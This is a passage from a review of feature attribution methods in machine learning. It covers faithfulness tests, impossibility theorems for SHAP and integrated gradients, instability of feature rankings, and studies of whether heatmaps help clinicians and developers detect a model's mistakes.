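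In January 2026, Huang and Chan pointed out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving every token a high score, because the test then keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better, while DeepLIFT's scores kept 20 words and got 0.087. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words.

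Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.01 keep 13 percent of the tokens on average. With α = ½, they become 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 30 percent. The order stays the same, and another method's scores can be adjusted to the same 30 percent. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

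They compared eight attribution methods and random scores on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using five sets of classification and text-generation tasks. With the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models. But seven of the eight methods were nearly tied, with averages between 0.487 and 0.505 on one model and between 0.454 and 0.467 on the other.

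For soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. The methods generally beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need that much context to do the tasks at all, or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but zero embeddings are still unlike real text. Because the test uses attribution scores as probabilities, a method can also do worse because of how its scores are spaced rather than how they are ordered. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM's evenly spread scores suit this kind of test better than they suit tests that use only the ranking.

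### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build the data so that they know which features matter. Khakzar describes generated pictures in which one label means that the picture contains a red rectangle. A network that learns this label must use some part of the rectangle, but it may use only the edges or one corner, so an attribution map that highlights only the edges could be right or wrong. The test can still expose serious errors, such as highlighting every object in every picture.

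Khakzar and colleagues therefore start from the trained model instead of the data, so they don't have to guess what the model learned. They adjust part of an input until it has a chosen effect on the model's output, then check whether the attributions reflect that effect.

Even someone who knows exactly how a model works may have to decide what the scores should measure before judging which scores are correct. Khakzar gives the example of a network that can recognize a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers. This is another logical OR, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value give different scores.

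Planted answers are clearest for features that the model ignores, because those features had no part in producing the output. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs come close to providing such features, since a network can only do well by ignoring one half of the image. But their network was only about 77 percent accurate, so it may have responded somewhat to the irrelevant half.

The 2026 tests of FlashTrace and DeltaTrace on language models used long texts with hidden facts. If a fact is an arbitrary number that appears only once, the model cannot have learned it in training, so a correct answer must depend on that part of the text. This is strong evidence that the number deserves credit, but it does not establish how much credit the question deserves for specifying which number to find.

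### Disagreement between methods and between tests

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues measured how closely six attribution methods agreed on the same predictions in four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They called this "the disagreement problem".

When the correlation is low, one method's heatmap is weak evidence of what another method would highlight. Khakzar warns that this is dangerous in medicine, where a clinician may trust a model because one map happens to highlight the expected part of a scan. A low correlation does not prove any of the methods wrong, however, since they may measure different things, as with the two investments in the first section.

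Tests of faithfulness disagree as well:

| Method, on images | Random weights | ROAR | Yona and Greenfeld's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Worse than random | Highlights the relevant object |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same when the last layer is random | Worse than random | Highlights the relevant object |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than random | – |
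| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Among the best on small images | – |

Grad-CAM does well in both tests that included it, although its smooth maps may have helped it in ROAR. Guided backpropagation does badly in the first two tests, and the theory explains why its maps barely depend on the class. Together, these results and the theory are stronger evidence against it than a single failed test would be.

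The plain gradient has the most contradictory results, but they are consistent with what it measures. It passes the random-weights test because it depends on the weights. It measures the effect of very small changes, so it may not identify the pixels whose removal would destroy the most information.

The tests can also rank two methods in opposite orders. When a language model had to find several hidden values, DeltaTrace identified more of the planted evidence than FlashTrace but had worse deletion scores. One test is therefore not enough to show that a method is faithful in general. The random-weights test can show that a method is unsuitable for explaining a model's decisions, but choosing among the methods that pass requires a test that matches the intended use. For example, if someone wants to know which passages an answer depended on, results on planted facts matter more than results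 on ROAR.

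## What can attribution scores provably not tell?

A proof can cover every model of a given kind, whereas experiments can only test an attribution method on particular models and data. People often use attribution scores to try to predict how the output would change if a feature were slightly different. The best-known proof about attribution, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), shows that scores from integrated gradients or SHAP can be no better than guessing for this purpose.

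Their two practical examples are recourse, where someone wants to know how income affects the predicted probability of defaulting on a loan, and detecting spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature raises the output. The user sees the scores and answers yes or no by some rule. Two numbers, borrowed from statistics, describe how good the rule is:

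- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of a correct yes, over all models whose output rises.
- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of a correct no, over all models whose output does not rise.

A perfect rule has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, then every rule satisfies

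specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule based on the scores can therefore beat one that ignores them.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, so that by completeness the only score is f(1) − f(0). Each of the following four models consists of straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score | Small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
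| A | −2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | Raises the output |
| B | −2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 | Lowers the output |
| C | 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | Raises the output |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 | Lowers the output |

A user who sees a score of 2 cannot tell A from B. If the user answers yes with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. Sensitivity is then at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the prediction does not help, because all four models output 0 at the input. We can also produce any other score by changing f(0), while keeping the function the same between 0.9 and 1.1.

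Linearity extends the argument to several features. For the two-unit network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁), integrated gradients gives (6, −2) at the input (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If we add a third unit, 10 ReLU(1 − x₁), the output near (2, 1) stays the same, because the unit is off whenever x₁ is above 1. Raising x₁ slightly still raises the output at a rate of 3. But the new unit contributes 10 at the baseline, so its contribution falls by 10 between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients assigns this whole change to x₁, the only feature the unit depends on. By linearity, the score of x₁ drops from 6 to −4, and its Shapley value drops from 2.5 to −7.5.

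Changing the constant could give x₁ any other score, and a similar unit for x₂ could adjust x₂'s score. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have identical scores.

The failure can occur even when the function has no sharp bends. For example, let f = x², with baseline values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output over these baselines is 1/3, so the SHAP score is x² − 1/3. At x = 0.5 the score is about −0.08, although raising x raises the output. The score and the slope have opposite signs for x between 0 and 0.58 and for x below −0.58, which together make up half of the range.

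### Why the plain gradient escapes

The gradient at the input is 1 for models A and C and −1 for models B and D, which is the right answer for all four. Changing the function away from the input does not affect this gradient. The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete.

How well a gradient predicts the effect of changing a feature depends on how quickly the gradient itself can change. Suppose the gradient for a feature is 3 and changes by at most 4 per unit of the feature. Increasing the feature by d then changes the output by between 3d − 2d² and 3d + 2d², so any increase of less than 1.5 is certain to raise the output. Without a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, we can't tell from a gradient of 3 how an increase of any fixed size will affect the output.

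SmoothGrad and LIME also lack completeness, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they can still give wrong answers because they depend on the model's behavior over a wider area. For model B, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.05 gives about −0.9, which has the right sign. With a noise level of 0.5, it gives about +0.4 if the outer lines continue in both directions, because many of the noisy copies fall on the steep line to the left of 0.9. LIME can get the sign wrong in the same way if its kernel is wide.

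Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a more negative conclusion about gradients in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, because they require more of an explanation. An explanation rules out some of the functions the model could be, and they call it informative if the remaining set is less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, since the function can still do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if we know that the model's gradients and curvature are small. SHAP scores are informative for shallow decision trees, but not for decision trees in general.

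These results are compatible with the exception for the gradient. The gradient correctly describes the function at the input, but Günther and colleagues require it to narrow down what the whole function could be.

Gradients can also describe input changes that never happen. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example with two features, u and v, where v is 0 in every valid input. The functions f = 0 and g = v then agree on all valid inputs, but their gradients are (0, 0) and (0, 1). An analyst who cares only about valid inputs would see a difference that has no effect on the output for any of them.

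### Trained networks and direct queries

A proof about all possible functions doesn't show whether ordinary training produces the ones on which attribution fails. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the theorem also applies to neural networks trained on real data.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether earning up to $5,000 more would lower the predicted risk of default if everything else stayed the same. An analyst can check this by running the model at many incomes in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

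The number of runs can be modest. If the risk fails to fall for at least 10 percent of the incomes in the range, the chance that none of 30 randomly chosen incomes reveals the problem is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, however irregular the model is. Ruling out a narrower exception would require either more runs or a limit on how fast the output can change.

Occlusion is already a direct query of this kind, since each score is the measured effect of covering one region. To test the watermark's effect, the developer can add it to some images, remove it from others and compare the outputs. But the developer has to suspect the watermark first. A heatmap could still be useful to someone who doesn't yet know which of thousands of features to test.

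Haufe and colleagues want the whole field to start from definite questions in this way, and they expect different uses to need different definitions of a correct explanation.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about what follows when an attribution method has both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Some later work misreports it. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

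What follows is a statement about the worst case. For any rule, there are models on which it does no better than guessing, but the rule may do well on others. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the negative result to overly general assumptions, and they prove a positive result for smooth models. If a method is complete and linear and gives nothing to unused features, its scores equal the gradient times the feature's displacement from the baseline, plus a remainder. If features lie between 0 and 1 and the scores change by at most L times any change in the model's output, the size of the remainder is at most

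L × d × M / 2,

where d is the number of features and M is the model's largest curvature. For a linear model M is 0, and dividing a score by the displacement gives the exact effect of a small change.

The bound is most useful when there are few features. If L is 2 and M is 0.01, the remainder is at most 0.1 for ten features. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, the bound is about 500, which is useless if the output is a probability.

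The theorem also assumes that the user has scores for only one input. Models A and B have the same score at 1, but their scores at 1.1 are 2.1 and 1.9, and scores at many inputs would trace out each function up to a constant. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* shows this for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, where plotting SHAP values against feature values reproduces the curves. Interactions make these plots harder to read because a feature's score then also depends on the other features.

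Günther and colleagues suggest adding other information. A developer could disclose that the model is simple or robust, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. This information matters because developers can deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions.

Model B's score of 2 still correctly measures how much higher the output is at the input than at the baseline, but it can't be used to infer what a further small increase in the input would do. The theorem does not address the separate question of how to divide the difference in output from a meaningful baseline among the inputs.

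It also covers only continuous features, and only the version of SHAP that averages over absent features independently of the present ones. A word is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly. If it is the only feature, its score is exactly the effect of removing it. With more features, the scores can still mislead, since AND and OR have the same Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews further flaws of SHAP scores, compares Shapley values with logic-based definitions of explanation, and describes corrected scores meant to avoid the flaws.

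### Replies from defenders

Defenders of attribution mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified models that are not strictly true. On this view, an imperfect attribution is acceptable as long as its users know its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests.

Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers expected the insulin-producing beta cells to matter most, but the best classifier focused on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve structures. The heatmaps also led the team to measure the distance between clusters of hormone-producing cells and fat cells. This distance was significantly smaller in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

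The measured distances support that finding, whether or not the heatmaps were faithful. This answers the theorem well for exploratory research, where a misleading heatmap mainly wastes time. But it does not show that attributions suggest better hypotheses than other methods would, and Oh acknowledges relying on a single case.

In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) draw a related distinction between using explanations to question a model and using them to justify its decisions. An attribution that leads a developer to a bug has served its purpose once the developer confirms the bug. When a bank gives a rejected applicant a list of scores, no such confirmation follows, so the scores themselves have to be right. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods would be appropriate for providing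 these explanations without additional information.

Mindful Modeler defends these methods on more practical grounds, arguing that a method shouldn't be abandoned just because it misleads in some scenario. In the author's experience, different methods usually gave a coherent picture of the same model. But the author calls this evidence anecdotal and concedes that measuring whether explanations do more good than harm would be nearly infeasible. SHAP's agreement with simple additive models is also limited support, because those models are easy to understand without SHAP.

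Other researchers have responded by dropping one or both axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason for making its attribution method for large models neither complete nor linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness. In one version of their approach, for two features between 0 and 1, the score of x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies from 0 to 1.

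The theorem doesn't cover a method that drops one of its axioms, but that method's scores can still be uninformative. For example, if a model ignores x₂, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's score for x₁ is the model's output, so a user learns nothing from it about the effect of changing x₁.

### Rankings when features are correlated

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem, from May 2026, concerns a different use of attribution, which is to rank features by their overall importance. A common measure is a feature's average absolute SHAP score over a data set. They define three properties that a ranking might have:

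- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with whether the scores add up.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features, some pair of trained models scores them in opposite orders. This can easily happen when the features carry nearly the same information, since equally good models can rely on either one. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

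Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete, and that income scores above debt in one model but below it in another. Because the ranking is complete, it has to put one of the two inputs first, say income. Because it is stable, it also puts income first for the second model. But to be faithful to the second model, it would have to put debt first, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only that the two disagreeing models exist, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. In their survey, 68 percent of 77 public data sets had unstable rankings. In breast cancer data, retraining reversed the order of one pair of correlated features 48 percent of the time.

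The Lean files also contain more detailed results that depend on assumptions about how models use correlated features. One result predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, a type of model built from many small decision trees will use one feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In trained models, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean can verify that a prediction follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit real models.

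Allowing ties avoids this problem. Caraker and colleagues train many models, average each feature's scores over them, and report a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. If one model gives income and debt scores of 5 and 3 and another gives 3 and 5, both features average 4 and tie. When they averaged over at least 25 models, the order reversed less than 1 percent of the time.

An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to learn, which suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information. A rejected loan applicant is asking about the one model that made the decision. A ranking for that model can be both faithful and complete, because it does not need to match any other model.

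Neural networks' heatmaps are similarly unstable. *Signal or noise?* retrained networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using the same data but different random seeds. All of the networks performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognizing the heart's normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the recording should matter.

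*Signal or noise?* relates this result to implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. But networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so each heatmap could be correct for its own network. The low correlation is a stronger reason to doubt that one network's heatmap shows something about the heart than to doubt that it explains that network.

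## Do attributions help people find a model's mistakes?

The best-known success of attribution is the discovery that an image classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the details in 2019. They computed relevance maps for a classifier trained on a standard collection of labeled photographs. In some horse pictures, the maps highlighted the tag, a line of text near the edge, instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Because the test pictures came from the same collection, the classifier's accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

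Lapuschkin and colleagues found the pattern by using a clustering algorithm to group similar maps within each class. One of the groups for "horse" consisted of pictures with the tag. They then checked the pattern by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

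To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues built a flawed classifier on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students gave their opinion of the classifier, then saw LIME's explanations and gave it again:

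| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the task was easy. The model's two errors already suggested that it was relying on snow, and nearly half the students had guessed this without help. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs a second time without attributions.

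### Flaws that nobody suspects

A developer usually doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that situation. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they inserted a signal unrelated to the task: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might have the tag.

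To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's score was the fraction of these images that it then assigned to the tagged class. They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

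| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they also resembled the ideal map when the model ignored the tag, and for dogs the normal model's gradient maps matched it slightly better than the spurious model's did. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps. Still, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the problem, even to someone looking for it.

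To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without it. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. They conclude that such a user would not discover the problem from the maps. The lower scores are ambiguous. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, they mean the maps looked quite different, but a user rarely has a flawless copy of the model to compare against, and heatmaps also differ between networks retrained with only the random seed changed. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown correlations.

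The strongest evidence in the 2022 study comes from its 200 human participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They judged whether to deploy a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious signals. These were the median ratings for the spurious model:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
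|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Among participants without a warning, heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, but this left the typical participant undecided. Only the group that was warned and given TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the analyst has chosen, such as the tag, so someone has to think of the concept first.

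### Clinicians shown a biased model

The best evidence from people doing their own jobs comes from medicine. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing hospital patients' acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The AI explained its predictions with heatmaps on the X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with these explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

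Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. One such model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

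| | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary by Patient Safety Learning, reports that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. One likely reason is that a patient's age has no single location in an X-ray. A heatmap can show which part of the image affected the prediction, but not that the model reacts to old age.

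### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the prediction more directly. They asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees, 29 of whom finished, to read 25 brain scans and decide whether each tumor was a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma. For each scan, the doctors first gave their own answer. They could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best on faithfulness to this model.

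Doctors averaged 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw the heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI alone was right on 88 percent of the scans, about the same as the doctors with its help.

Overall accuracy hides what happened when the AI was wrong. The counts that Jin and colleagues report allow the decisions to be separated:

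| Share of correct decisions | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

The AI's wrong predictions led doctors to abandon eight correct answers. After they saw the heatmaps, the number of correct answers in this group rose by only one. Across all the scans, doctors changed 13 decisions after seeing a heatmap, and four of those changes were mistakes.

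The doctors also rated how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgment, from 0 to 10. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, and one for a wrong prediction averaged 4.1, so a sensible-looking heatmap doesn't reliably indicate a correct prediction. Jin and colleagues add that the heatmaps gave doctors no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features to help them judge a doubtful prediction.

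The study has two weaknesses as a test of error detection. The AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the second row of the table rests on those few cases. The doctors also saw the heatmap only after they had answered twice. Cabitza (2023) found that order affected accuracy in studies of knee scans and heart recordings, where readers did better when they saw the AI's output before making their own judgment. In those studies too, explanations sometimes had no effect or a harmful one.

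### Other reader studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit. One of the two presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases; neither relied on ordinary heatmaps.

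The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this figure overstates the benefit of explanations. It includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, nearly all of which came from the prediction rather than the heatmap.

Several of the larger or more realistic studies found no benefit from heatmaps:

- In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients, and did not change their diagnoses.
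- In an experiment with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. Researchers had drawn these maps by hand, so an unfaithful attribution method was not to blame.
- An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked no more at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Highlighting a region can make wrong advice more persuasive. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2024) describes an experiment in which physicians read eight chest X-rays with correct or incorrect AI advice. The AI either marked part of the image or showed similar images from earlier patients. The researchers warn that physicians may rely too much on advice that points to a specific area.

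*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a positive result. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. But they always read the images without the maps first, so familiarity with the images could explain the improvement. The maps also showed where the model detected a tumor, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

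### Explanations that give a reason

A heatmap shows where a model found evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe how this can mislead. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist may look there, find a known sign of melanoma and assume the model used it. But the model may have reacted to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

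One system marks the features it detects in an image and names them in terms dermatologists use. It learned to do this from images that dermatologists had annotated. Compared with the same kind of support without explanations, it increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

A later version did improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 79.9 percent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, although 20 dermatologists got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. The dermatologists saw the explanations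 after diagnosing the same images without them, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

Even if the whole gain is real, the heatmaps may not have caused it, because these explanations also gave a reason in words. An MIT-led study of skin diagnosis found that the benefits and risks of explanations depend on the user's expertise, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

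### Heatmaps compared with expert outlines

Many studies check whether the heatmap covers the disease, without testing whether it helps a human reader. Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark for this in 2022, using chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined ten kinds of findings. Its "hit rate" is the share of cases in which the map's highest point lies inside the outline. Every attribution method they tested located the findings less accurately than a radiologist did.

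Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used the same benchmark to test a classifier that explains itself. It cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, computes a separate logit for each patch and averages them. A patch's logit is therefore exactly its contribution to the result, with no need for a propagation rule or a baseline. The classifier was about as accurate as a standard network of the same type, which they explained with Grad-CAM:

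| Hit rate | Grad-CAM, standard network | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Results for mammograms are similar. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies. In the one that compared heatmap methods directly, the heatmap's highest point fell inside the box drawn by the radiologist in 41 percent of cases for Grad-CAM, and in 30 and 35 percent for two related methods. The rates were almost the same when the classifier had correctly detected a cancer. None of the 14 studies tested whether the explanations helped a radiologist.

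The MedicalPatchNet result suggests that these low rates have causes other than the attribution methods, which are often blamed. Its map is exact at the level of patches, but the map's highest point still misses the outline in about half the cases. Some misses may occur because the patches are large compared with a small lesion. In others, the model probably relied on something outside the outline.

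Wienholt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical data set in which every X-ray with a fracture has the letter R in the corner and every X-ray without one has an L. A network trained on it learns to read only the letters. A faithful heatmap would highlight the letter and score zero when compared with the outlines of the fractures. A method that highlighted random pieces of bone would sometimes hit a fracture and score higher.

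A similar case occurred in their own data. The models wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung in one X-ray, and all four kinds of map pointed to a chest tube. Doctors use such tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the tube is a natural shortcut for a model to learn. A localization test would count these maps as misses, although they revealed the likely cause of the error.

Attributions can also differ from radiologists' outlines without the model being flawed. Radiologists outline the whole enlarged heart, but a classifier may be able to recognize it from its edges alone. Pesapane and colleagues describe a similar case for models that predict breast cancer. The attributions were concentrated near lesions for cancers within about a year, but spread over general features of the breast for cancers more than three years away. This is reasonable because there may be no lesion to find yet.

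Agreement with experts is a useful measure for a tool meant to locate disease, but cases where the attribution and the experts disagree are more interesting when the goal is to find a model's mistakes. Those cases are only informative if the attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects which inputs the model actually used.

### What the successful cases had in common

In the husky study, the students had reason to suspect the background before they saw any explanation, because two of the ten predictions were wrong and both errors involved the background. The explanations let them confirm that guess. Adebayo and colleagues' advice for using heatmaps also assumes that the analyst already suspects a particular signal, since they recommend choosing images that contain it and computing the attribution for the class it might indicate. An analyst with no such suspicion may never look at the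 right images. For example, if a model relies on a tag in some X-rays, a heatmap of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight it.

The horse case shows how an analyst can find a feature that a model may be wrongly relying on. Relevance in the corner of one photograph's heatmap is easy to dismiss as noise, but the same pattern in a group of heatmaps from a single class needs an explanation. Comparing heatmaps in this way works best for visible signals that stay in one place. Blur, a scanner's overall contrast or a patient's age can affect the whole image, and the heatmaps may then show no pattern that a person would recognize.

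The follow-up experiment matters most, because in the tests with dogs the maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it. Lapuschkin and colleagues could be confident about the horses because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. The equivalent for the chest tube would be to edit it out of the X-ray and see whether the diagnosis disappears.

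Developers can do all this before a model goes into use, with thousands of images and as many edits as they like, but a doctor deciding about one patient sees a single map and has no practical way to run the experiment.
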